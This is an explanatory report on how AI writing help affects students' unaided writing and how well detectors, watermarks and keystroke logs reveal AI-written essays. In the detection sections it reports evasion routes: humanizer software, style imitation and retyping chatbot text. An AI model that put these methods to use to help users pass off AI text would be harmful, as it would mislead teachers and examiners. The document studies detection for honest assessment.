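If AI help teaches a student to write, part of her higher score reflects what she has learned. Suppose the girl with the tai chi article, who earned 4 marks alone and 12 with a chatbot, gets 12 again on an assisted article a term later. Her teacher can't tell from that score whether the inflation has changed. It has fallen from 8 marks to 6 if she has learned enough to earn 6 alone, but risen to 9 if she has stopped practising and would now earn only 3.

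To find out whether writing with AI makes students better at writing without it, researchers need unaided essays and a comparison group, because most students improve over a term of lessons anyway. The Chinese study of homework and exams did not test writing separately, but a few experiments have.

### An essay with AI, then one without

For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States into supervised computer labs. The students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. Contractor and Reyes randomly chose the labs where students could use AI, and gave those students a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. About two thirds of the students with access used it. Everyone then took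 a short knowledge test without help.

About a week later, 205 of the students came back, not knowing they would face more tests. They answered ten questions and wrote a 20-minute essay on a new question about the same subject, this time without AI or notes. An LLM rated both sets of essays, as did human graders who did not know which students had had access to AI.

Students with access to AI wrote first essays that were 0.34 SD better, and their unaided essays a week later were 0.24 SD better. Their advantage on the knowledge tests was 0.28 SD on the first day and 0.21 SD a week later. The result for the unaided essays is less certain than the result for the first essays, since a difference that large would turn up about 8% of the time even if AI access had no effect. Still, half an hour with ChatGPT probably improved these students' later essays, and there is no sign that it made them worse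 on average.

The estimates have changed between drafts of the paper. The gain on the first knowledge test barely moved, from 0.25 SD in the March 2026 version to 0.27 SD in the July version. But the July version described the gain in the assisted essays as small and imprecise, while the October version puts it at 0.34 SD. The finding that students learned something is therefore more reliable than the exact estimate of how much AI raised the first essay's score.

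### Why the difference isn't simply inflation

Subtracting 0.24 from 0.34 leaves 0.10 SD, but this estimate is too imprecise to show that 0.10 SD of the gain was inflation and the other 0.24 was real learning. On the graders' ten-point scale, the two gains were 0.45 and 0.33 points. If we treat their errors as independent, the difference between them could be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.7 points.

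The two essays also weren't comparable tasks. Students had up to 35 minutes and reading material for the first, but wrote the second from memory in 20 minutes. Without AI, they averaged 5.5 on the first and 4.5 on the second. By the following week, students had forgotten some of what they had learned, so their second essays may understate what they could have done alone at the first session.

Results also varied widely between students, which the average doesn't show. A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the AI users into those who had ChatGPT help them with the work, for instance by explaining concepts, and those who had it do the work for them. The table compares each group's essays with those of students who had no access to AI.

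| How students used ChatGPT | Share of AI users | First essay, with AI (SD) | Second essay, without AI (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Did both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Had it do the work | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The same subtraction gives 1.64 SD for students who had ChatGPT do the work and slightly less than zero for those who worked with it. A teacher who assumed inflation of 0.10 SD for everyone would greatly underestimate it for the first group.

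These students chose how to use ChatGPT, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. The 9% who outsourced were only six or seven people, but their advantage fell by more than chance would easily explain. The students who worked with ChatGPT had no clear advantage on the first essay, so they had little advantage to lose. On the knowledge test, they kept most of their advantage, which was 0.34 SD on the first day and 0.24 SD a week later.

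### Better writing or better knowledge?

A student who understands carbon capture will write a better essay about it even if her writing skill hasn't improved. In the unaided Middlebury essays, the largest gain was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD), which better knowledge of the subject would produce. Style and clarity improved by 0.27 SD. That looks more like a gain in writing skill, but people also write more clearly about things they understand. The gain in organisation was only 0.15 SD and could easily be due to chance.

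An unaided essay on an unrelated subject would have helped to separate the two. The students with AI spent about 48% of their time writing, compared with 53% for the others, and spent more of it reading and searching. So if they became better writers, they did so with slightly less practice.

An older experiment, *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (Fan et al., 2024), found a different pattern. It compared 117 university students who did a writing task with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing-analysis software, or with no extra help. The ChatGPT group's essays improved most, but these students gained no more knowledge than the others and were no better at applying it elsewhere. Most of the AI users at Middlebury asked ChatGPT to explain the subject, which may be why they learned more.

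The Middlebury result also depends on the fixed study time. Students in the lab had little else to do, so both groups worked for about 33 minutes. At home, a student can use ChatGPT to finish early, as many of the Chinese pupils apparently did. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether AI raises learning when students choose how long to work.

### Learning from one good example

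Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, tested writing skill more directly, in three experiments with adults recruited online. Everyone took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as leaving out needless words and making the text easy to read, then practised by rewriting a poorly written cover letter. Some had an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the same principles. At the end, everyone improved a new letter without AI.

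| People in the experiment | AI practice compared with | Advantage on the unaided letter (SD) | Advantage a day later (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,238 | Practising alone | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 2,997 | Feedback from professional editors | 0.20 | Not tested |
| 2,997 (same experiment) | Searching Google for examples and tips | 0.46 | Not tested |
| 2,003 | Practising alone | 0.34 | 0.29 |

People who practised with AI learned more despite putting in less effort. In the first experiment, they said they had tried less hard and typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone.

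In the third experiment, another group wrote nothing during practice and only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten. When they then wrote a letter without help, they scored 0.37 SD higher than people who had practised alone, and 0.32 SD higher a day later. They did as well as people who had used the tool themselves, so the benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example. Teachers have long used model essays for this purpose, but an AI can produce one in seconds from the text the learner is working on.

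This experiment also gives a better idea than the Middlebury one of how much the tool inflated scores, because the practice and the test were the same kind of task. During practice, people with the tool scored 1.22 SD higher than those working alone, but their lead was 0.34 SD on the test, when they no longer had it. If scores were similarly spread out both times, a little over a quarter of the assisted advantage was real skill and the rest was inflation.

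The test was narrow, though, because GPT-4o scored the letters on the five principles that the lesson had taught and the tool had applied. People were less impressed when they compared pairs of letters from the first experiment and chose which applicant they would rather interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI won 54% of their comparisons, and letters by people who had practised alone won 50%. In the second experiment, people liked the letters of the AI group and the editors' group equally. Practising alone was also a weak alternative, since a day later people who had done it wrote no better than people who hadn't practised.

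A cover letter has a fairly fixed form, so one good example shows most of what the next letter needs. An essay on a new question needs different ideas in a different order, which a student can't copy from the last essay.

### Answers in mathematics

An AI's answer to a mathematics problem may teach even less, because it needn't show the steps. In the best-known experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high-school students GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Unrestricted access raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%, as Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. Another group's version gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, which largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

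Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary study, using records from the mathematics platform ALEKS. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by about 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. The records don't show which students used AI.

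A learner can learn more from a finished piece of writing than from the answer to a mathematics problem. When she reads a good paragraph, she can see the sentence patterns and linking words she will need, even if she can't see why the writer chose them. This may be why merely looking at AI output helped people with cover letters, while having the answers hurt students in mathematics. Nobody has tested that explanation by running the same experiment in both subjects.

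### A term or more of English lessons

Second-language learners need to improve over months, and evidence over that length of time is weaker. In Thomas and Huntley's Japanese study, the students wrote five 15-minute drafts in class before editing them alone or with ChatGPT. The researchers scored only the unaided drafts, on a 0-to-4 scale that combined length, variety of vocabulary, relevance and accuracy. Between the first and fourth drafts, the average rose from 2.77 to 2.97 in the group that edited alone and from 2.82 to 2.97 in the ChatGPT group. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant.

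Accuracy was the only measure that seemed to favour ChatGPT. Students who edited with it went from 11.6 errors per 100 words to 10.0, while the other group went from 10.5 to 14.3. But the ChatGPT group had always spent the previous 45 minutes reading English, which may have helped. Thomas and Huntley left the fifth draft out of this comparison because its topic seemed harder. On that draft, the ChatGPT group made more errors than the other group (about 20 per 100 words against 18).

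The scoring was also crude. Longer texts tend to repeat more words, so a student who wrote more gained points for length but lost some for variety. The students edited outside class, so some of those who were supposed to work alone may have used ChatGPT. The study is good evidence against a large benefit from having ChatGPT comment on finished drafts, but it could have missed a small one.

*Examining the Effects of Structured ChatGPT Use on First-Year ESL Writing Development* (Massoud, Zhang and McQuilling, 2026) followed 30 Japanese students for two semesters. A class of 18 used ChatGPT for ideas, organisation and grammar questions but could not paste in its text, while a class of 12 did not use it. Both classes scored lower on the final timed essay than on the first because the final task was harder. Scores for spelling, punctuation and similar matters fell by 0.8 points out of 5 in the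 ChatGPT class and by 1.7 in the other. The researchers call this difference significant, but they used a one-tailed test, which can detect only a benefit. An ordinary two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Scores for grammar, vocabulary and content fell by similar amounts in both classes.

A Jordanian experiment produced more encouraging results. *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* (Aldamen, Alawneh and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching argumentative writing to 120 upper-intermediate university students. One group had no ChatGPT. A second used it in the ordinary way but could not ask for a whole essay or paragraph. A third used a version that asked one question at a time, made students state their own claim first and left the final wording to them. All three groups wrote supervised essays without AI before the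 lessons, straight after them and four weeks later. The average scores out of 20 are shown below.

| Group | Before | Straight after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | 10.6 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 9.8 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| ChatGPT that asks questions | 10.4 | 13.8 | 13.6 |

After adjusting for differences at the start, the researchers estimate that four weeks later the questioning version had added 1.65 points compared with no ChatGPT and 0.92 compared with ordinary ChatGPT. They estimate that ordinary ChatGPT added 0.72 points compared with none, but this is because the group using it started lower, as the two groups' final averages were almost the same.

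The logs are consistent with the idea that students learn more when they do the writing themselves. When material from ordinary ChatGPT appeared in a student's draft, the student had copied it with little change 52.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% of the time with the questioning version.

But each method had only two classes, so one strong class could have produced some of the difference. The questioning version also drilled students in giving reasons and considering counterexamples, which the markers rewarded, and the test essays covered the same themes as the lessons. As at Middlebury, some of the gain may come from better thinking about one subject.

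Less proficient students may retain much less of what they write with AI. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025) studied 133 Korean pupils aged 13 and 14 who used an LLM that offered hints for building English sentences. With the LLM, even the weakest group got 86.2% of their sentences grammatically right. When the pupils wrote on the same topic without help two or three weeks later, the strongest group correctly reused 65.8% of the sentences they had built with the LLM, the middle group 37.8% and the weakest 14.0%.

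The researchers sorted pupils into these groups by their marks on the unaided essay. A pupil who remembered more correct sentences would have earned a higher mark for that reason, so the comparison exaggerates how much prior ability matters. The study also had no group that worked without the LLM, and remembering a sentence about a local temple doesn't show that a pupil can write a new one. Still, it is worrying that the weakest pupils remembered so little. They asked the LLM for whole or partial sentences more often, and showed confusion or annoyance about three times as often as the strongest group.

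Even when learners pick up a point of grammar, their essays may not improve soon. *Explanations from ChatGPT* (2026) reports that explanations helped intermediate language learners with the specific tasks they practised but did not improve their overall writing quality.

### Do learners overrate themselves?

A student who overestimates her English because a chatbot helped her write may skip lessons she needs. The larger experiments found little sign of such overconfidence. At Middlebury, students with AI scored better than those without it but rated their knowledge no higher. After the second test, both groups estimated that they had answered about 37% or 38% of the questions correctly, but the true average was 51%.

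Students who had not had access to AI overestimated its effect. They guessed that access would have raised their test scores by 25.5 percentage points. Students with access put the gain at 3.0 points, close to the estimated effect of 3.9. In the cover-letter experiments, Lira and colleagues likewise found that people who had practised with AI rated their own writing about as highly as people who had practised alone rated theirs.

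A Korean pilot study, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), measured writing self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can handle a writing task. Undergraduates wrote two argumentative essays, with ChatGPT helping with ideas, the text, both or neither, and rated how well they had managed from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged 82 with both kinds of help and 62 with none. But the study had only 13 participants, and only two of them wrote without help. One of those two was used to writing with AI and gave very low ratings. The confidence intervals for all differences between groups include zero.

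All five students who had help only with the text felt less confident after the second essay than after the first, by about 6 points on average. Song and colleagues suggest that seeing ChatGPT's polished version made the students' own writing look worse, which would be the opposite of overconfidence. But the students were rating essays that ChatGPT had partly written, so a high rating might have been accurate. To detect overrating, researchers would have to ask students to predict their mark on an unaided essay and then have them write it.

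Greater confidence can also be justified. In *Beyond grammar* (Huang and Chen, 2026), learners of Chinese who felt more confident after a period of ChatGPT feedback tended to improve more in their writing.

Other people may be easier to mislead than the learners themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. Predictions based on their performance with AI overestimated their later performance without it. A teacher who judges a student by her assisted essays is making the same kind of prediction. Getting high marks from that teacher month after month might also affect the student's opinion of herself, an effect that none of these short experiments reproduced.

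### Which uses leave skill behind

Writing skill seems most likely to last when the learner asks for explanations, answers questions about her argument, or studies a good version of a text she has tried to write, and least likely to last when she hands in what the LLM wrote. Randomised experiments in other subjects mostly support this. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool, for instance by having it withhold answers or by requiring students to take notes. In four, learners steered towards doing more of the work themselves scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference.

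Weak writers often gain most while they have AI, but it is less clear that they learn the most. The July version of the Middlebury paper reported larger learning gains among students with better grades and SAT scores. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. But Lira and colleagues found that people learned about equally from AI whatever their initial skill, and in the Argentine experiment adults with less education kept some of their gains on a follow-up task without AI. If weak writers do learn less, AI could narrow the gap in homework marks while the gap in unaided writing grows.

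None of these studies followed learners' writing for long after the help stopped. The gap before testing was a day in the cover-letter study, a week at Middlebury, two or three weeks in Korea and four weeks in Jordan. The Japanese studies lasted one and two semesters, but their students kept using ChatGPT between the tests. The Middlebury and Japanese students used older models, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Current models can give better explanations and examples, but they also make it easier to have the model write the whole essay, and no experiment has yet measured the net effect of these changes on students' unaided writing.

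## Can AI help be detected in the finished essay?

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote the tai chi article could paste it into a detector, a program that uses differences between how people and LLMs write to estimate whether an LLM produced a text. Plagiarism software wouldn't help her, because an LLM's article usually has no original to match.

### What detectors look for

One difference is predictability. An LLM gives every possible next word a probability and mostly picks likely ones. To measure how predictable a finished text is, a program runs it through an LLM and averages the "surprise" of its N words:

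average surprise = −(1/N) × the sum of ln P(each word, given the words before it)

If the LLM gives "park" a probability of 0.5 after "Old people practise tai chi in the", that word adds 0.69 to the sum. "Stairwell", with a probability of 0.001, adds 6.9. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average surprise.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured this in Czech. Published human texts averaged 3.30 in surprise, and GPT-4o's texts in the same style averaged 2.14. These correspond to perplexities of 27 and 8.5, which means that predicting each word was about as hard for the program as choosing among 27 equally likely words in the human texts, but only 8 or 9 in GPT-4o's. However, thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, averaged 2.34, so a cutoff that works for magazine articles could flag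 most honest academic writing.

Trained classifiers can use many more features. Their developers collect essays by people and by LLMs, and a program learns which patterns separate the two sets. It may miss essays by an LLM that wasn't represented in the training set. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, trained a separate detector for each of several OpenAI models, using answers to two GRE questions. Detectors trained on one older model mostly recognised essays by the other older models, but did poorly on essays by GPT-5 and o4-mini. A detector trained on essays from all the models did well on essays by each of them.

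A watermark is a statistical pattern that an LLM's maker builds into its output. Suppose the LLM favours a secret half of the vocabulary. In a 300-word article, an unaided writer would use about 150 words from that half, give or take 9, so an article with 210 of them almost certainly came from the LLM. But if a student rewrote two thirds of the article herself, the count would fall to about 170, which an unaided writer would reach about 1% of the time. Hao adds that watermarking requires every developer to cooperate, and that a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

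The teacher could also compare the article with the girl's earlier writing. This works only if she wrote the earlier pieces herself, and even then a change in style might mean that her English has improved. Hao recommends having students do some writing under supervision so that teachers have something reliable to compare with homework. For exams with a few fixed questions, he describes how examiners could have an LLM answer each question perhaps 200 times and look for overlap with candidates' essays.

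The best LLMs can now usually tell whether AI wrote a text. Asking a chatbot was a poor method until recently, and Hao's advice against it, from March 2026, is already out of date for these models. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 LLMs with the same instructions on a sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was right 94% of the time. Some of these models can also name the person who wrote an unsigned text, but only if they already know that person's writing. Claude Opus 5.5 named none of the unknown writers of 91 stories, so a chatbot is unlikely to recognise a student's style from memory.

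### Essays written entirely by an LLM

Good detectors now recognise nearly all text that an LLM wrote from a simple request. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages that well-known writers had published before ChatGPT and 297 passages by LLMs. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. Each detector missed at most 1% of the LLM passages.

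Desai and colleagues ran a larger test, on about 36,000 documents that included student essays. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the main finding is that general chatbots now do as well as the company's detector.

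Detectors do less well when students try to avoid them. Epoch AI also gave LLMs five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The three detectors missed 10% to 18% of these imitations overall, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing. A student could do the same with her own old essays, and a teacher who compared the result with her earlier work would probably also find it harder to catch.

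Some detectors are less accurate than Pangram. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one based on a language model called RoBERTa. The free detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human texts as AI-generated, depending on the genre. Teachers therefore can't assume that Pangram's results apply to a free tool.

### Polished and mixed essays

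*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on polished text, using abstracts of published research papers. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract or wrote a new one from the full paper. The table gives results for papers from 2013 to 2015, when LLMs could not have written the originals.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
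|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| LLM rewrote the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| LLM rewrote it after seeing the full paper | 80% | 45% |
| LLM wrote a new abstract from the paper | 97% | 84% |
| Any of the LLM versions, after a "humanizer" | 1.5% | 4% |

A humanizer is software that rewords AI text to avoid detection. Karr and colleagues conclude that an honest student who has an LLM polish her work runs a greater risk than a cheat who uses a humanizer. That follows from these figures, but the test covered only one humanizer, and the researchers didn't check whether its output still made sense. The polishing also went beyond correcting grammar, since the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human. The texts were academic abstracts, which differ from school essays.

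Whether flagging an AI-polished essay counts as an error depends on the rule the teacher wants to enforce. Desai and colleagues treated any human text that had passed through an LLM as AI prose, and the leading chatbots gave these texts the same label 77% to 81% of the time. But in the lightest version of one dataset, an LLM had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram's developers deliberately leave very light edits unflagged.

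Many schools allow students to use an LLM to improve a draft but not to write it. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) tested whether four research detectors could tell these uses apart, using student essays with eight levels of AI help. The best detector separated unaided essays from fully generated ones almost perfectly. They then set each detector to flag no more than 5% of student essays rewritten by an LLM, which they counted as permitted help. At that setting, each detector caught fewer than half of the fully generated essays.

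More recent methods are better at parts of this task. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares a simple statistical classifier with two versions of EditLens, a detector designed for edited text. The simple classifier was 93% accurate at distinguishing AI-edited from AI-generated text, but only 70% accurate at distinguishing AI-edited from purely human text. The better version of EditLens was 78% accurate on the first task and 93% on the second. A school would need both detectors to sort essays into human, AI-edited and AI-generated groups.

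Most promisingly, chatbots can judge the ideas in a text separately from its prose. In Desai and colleagues' sample, the leading models correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 96% to 99% of the texts that a person had planned and an LLM had written or polished. They correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 88% to 94% of the fully AI-written texts. This could help a teacher tell whether a student used AI to polish an essay or to produce all of it, and it weakens Karr and colleagues' claim that detectors can't do so. The models were less consistent on stories that people had written in their own words from an LLM's ideas. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon, another leading model, did so in only 30%.

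The test assigned each text's ideas and prose either to a person or to AI. Essays by the Hong Kong students who mixed several kinds of help with their own writing would not fit neatly into either category. Hao writes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify such mixed texts. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a study of stories and essays that people wrote together with an LLM. Detectors did poorly when the AI passages were short, when the person and the LLM alternated often, or when the person had edited the AI's sentences.

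A teacher who sees "98% AI-generated" in a detector's results could take it as the probability that an LLM wrote the essay, the probability that the student used one at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI (*Who Wrote This?*, 2026). Even detectors designed for edited text generally give one label or score for the whole document, so they don't show which parts an LLM changed (*MixDetect*, 2026).

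### How many accusations would be false?

Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays, 300 of them drafted by LLMs, and a detector catches 90% of those, or 270. If its false positive rate (the share of essays written without AI that it flags) is 1%, it also flags 7 of the other 700. So 7 of the 277 flagged students, or 2.5%, are innocent. If the rate is 10%, it flags 70 innocent students, who make up 21% of the 340 flagged. The share of flagged students who are innocent also depends on how common AI drafting is.

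| AI-drafted essays per 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 270 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 10% | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 30 | 1% | 27 | about 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 27 | 97 | 78% |

A teacher can't use a detector's false positive rate alone to work out how likely it is that a flagged student is innocent. In a class where almost nobody cheats, about one flag in four would be wrong even with a false positive rate of 1%.

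Developers and schools can lower the false positive rate by raising the score at which the detector flags an essay, but the detector then misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first decide how many false accusations they will accept, then choose the detector that catches the most AI text within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram was the only one of the four detectors they tested that caught nearly all the AI text. Their sample contained reviews, news, blogs, novels and résumés but no student essays, so a school would need to repeat the test on its own students' work.

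Many more honest students are flagged when some use an LLM to polish their writing. Suppose 200 of the 700 honest students had an LLM improve their own drafts, as their teacher allowed, and the detector flags 64% of these essays, as Pangram 3.2 did with the older abstracts. That adds 128 flags. Another 5 come from the 500 students who wrote alone, so 133 of the 403 flagged students, about a third, followed the rules. Better performance on purely human text wouldn't solve this, because an LLM did change the wording of those 128 essays.

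The risk of a false flag grows with the number of essays a student hands in. If a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, a student who writes 20 essays without AI help has an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style resembles an LLM's may be flagged repeatedly. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but a teacher might treat repeated flags against the same student as strong evidence of AI use.

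A student wrongly accused of using AI will find it hard to defend herself. Plagiarism software shows the passage she supposedly copied, but, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, an AI detector has no such evidence. Chatbots can list the features behind their verdict, but a list of suspicious phrases doesn't prove where they came from.

### Are second-language writers flagged more often?

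The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these human-written essays as AI-generated, and all seven flagged the same 18 essays. The detectors rarely flagged any of the 88 essays by American pupils aged about 13 or 14.

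Liang and colleagues thought the cause was limited vocabulary, which makes a text more predictable, and tested this by changing the vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that detectors flagged far fewer TOEFL essays as AI-written after ChatGPT had edited their word choices to sound more like a native speaker's, and flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT had simplified them.

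This was a serious problem with those detectors, but the sample was small and the two groups differed in age and task as well as first language. Researchers at ETS, which runs TOEFL and the GRE, later trained detectors on GRE essays. One of them, Yang Jiang, reports accuracy close to 100%. Hao, also at ETS, says this work, which used a much larger dataset, shows that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. ETS has an interest in showing that it can police its tests. It also has advantages that a teacher lacks, including known questions and thousands of genuine answers.

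Newer studies outside ETS mostly support its conclusion. Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero on essays from almost 7,500 applications to an American master's programme (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026). It flagged virtually none from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or those who had submitted English test scores. These applicants probably wrote much better English than a weak school pupil, so the result may not hold for the girl with the tai chi article.

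Al Ali and colleagues included learners with less advanced language skills, though in Czech. They found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector, including a commercial one. Learners' essays were less predictable than those of native pupils, with an average surprise of 3.48 compared with 3.19. Limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammar mistakes make it less predictable, and the mistakes had the larger effect in Czech, which has complicated word endings.

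Some free detectors remain unusable for second-language writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had submitted to an editing company. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. After human editors had improved the English, one detector's rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. The study has no native writers for comparison, so it can't measure bias against non-native writers, but it shows that some detectors respond to style even when no AI is involved.

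False positives also depend on the length of the text. The detection company Turnitin has said that its false positive rate was noticeably higher for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which are below its recommended minimum. The shorter task in Hong Kong's school-leaving exam asks for about 200 words, so practice homework for it would fall into that range.

Where a good detector is used, second-language writers' greater risk of unfair accusation now probably comes from permitted AI help. They have more reason to have an LLM polish their English, and polished text often triggers a flag. Some write in their first language and have an LLM translate it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's documentation lists AI translations as outside its intended use. In the 2025 admissions data, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants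 and 39% of domestic ones. The difference probably reflects real AI use, which the programme banned. In a course that allowed polishing or translation, the same gap would expose second-language writers to far more unfair accusations.

### How well do people recognise AI text?

Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each. Given one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written and one that it classed as human-written, the officers would find the first more suspicious about 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classed about 68% the same way. If GPTZero was right, an officer who acted on such suspicions would often be wrong.

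People who often use LLMs for writing can be much better at recognising AI text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a study in which five such people judged 300 non-fiction articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. They remained accurate even when the AI text had been paraphrased or the LLM had been told to sound human. But a school can rarely have five practised readers vote on every essay, and the study did not test learners' own writing that an LLM had polished. Gehring and Paaßen cite earlier research in which even experienced teachers could not reliably recognise AI text.

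Teachers may also act on a suspicion without saying so. The admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, and the gap remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged them. An honest student whose style looks artificial could lose marks this way without a chance to respond. For students who did use AI, the lower marks offset some of the score inflation, by an amount that depends on the reader.

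### Detector scores and exam marks

If detectors find students who have outsourced their work, those students should tend to do worse in supervised exams. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) at Purdue University tested this with homework from a course in the programming language C. Their paper, *Argus*, describes a system of the same name that looks for features of C the course hasn't taught and for an unusual style. The system also uses the saved history of each program, which provides evidence that the finished work doesn't. For example, it checks whether at least 30 new lines appeared at a rate of 15 or more a minute.

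Racovan and colleagues ran Argus on homework from six spring semesters and compared each student's average Argus score with their marks in written, supervised exams. In 2020, 2022 and 2023, Argus scores were mostly low, and their correlation with exam marks was either slightly positive or close to zero. The correlation then fell to −0.24 in 2024, −0.45 in 2025 and −0.54 in 2026. The same instructor taught all six semesters with similar homework, so the change is good evidence that Argus now detects something that came with LLMs.

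In 2026, staff also reviewed the most suspicious cases and concluded that 267 of 584 students had used LLMs. The flagged students averaged 61.9% in the exams, and the others 73.5%. Those with only one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%. This may be because students who outsource homework get less practice, but struggling students may also have turned to LLMs more often. The study has no earlier measure of ability to separate the two explanations.

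Essays would be harder to check this way. An introductory programming teacher can list the features students haven't learned yet, but pupils pick up English vocabulary and grammar from many places outside class.

### What a correct verdict leaves unknown

With a perfect detector, a teacher would learn only that a student had help, not how well she writes alone. If the school knew that an LLM wrote the whole tai chi article, it could discard the girl's score of 12, but it wouldn't know whether she would earn 4 or 11 by herself. It also couldn't assume that she is a weak writer, because strong students in the Chinese county data outsourced too.

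The Purdue results show that a flag reveals little about any one student. The correlation between Argus scores and exam marks was −0.54, so a teacher who used the scores to predict marks would typically make errors only about 16% smaller than if she predicted the class average for everyone. The scores are useful for deciding which students to talk to first, but they are far too imprecise to replace a mark.

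Even when a detector finds no AI-written text, the student may have written every sentence herself using an argument supplied by a chatbot, or a relative may have written the essay without AI. *Who Wrote This?* distinguishes between classifying a text, tracing how someone produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A school needs that certification to judge a student's unaided proficiency, but the finished essay contains no record of the conditions.

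## Can a record of the writing process show who did the work?

Process data are records of how someone made a text, such as keystrokes, draft versions and chat logs. If the girl had written her tai chi article in a program that kept these records, her teacher could see whether she typed its 400 words over an hour, with false starts and corrections, or pasted them in three blocks. A pasted block doesn't prove much, since she may have moved it from her own notes. And a student who expects her teacher to look for pasting can retype the chatbot's article. Much of the research is therefore about whether a log can distinguish composing from copying.

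### What copying looks like in a log

A keystroke logger records when a writer presses and releases each key. A program can use these times to find where she paused, how much she typed between pauses (a "burst"), what she deleted and where she went back to insert text. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) describes how people usually type when they compose. They pause for one to five seconds to plan, mostly between ideas and before complicated phrases. They then type about a clause at a time, with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds between keys, and go back to delete or add text.

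Someone copying has nothing to plan or reconsider, so she pauses to look at the source, often mid-phrase. The two columns below use invented figures to show what the girl's log might look like, depending on how she produced the article.

| | Composing the article | Typing out a chatbot's article |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 70 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Where the long pauses fall | Before sentences and new ideas | Wherever she looks back at the source |
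| Characters typed for every 100 in the final text | 125 | 105 |
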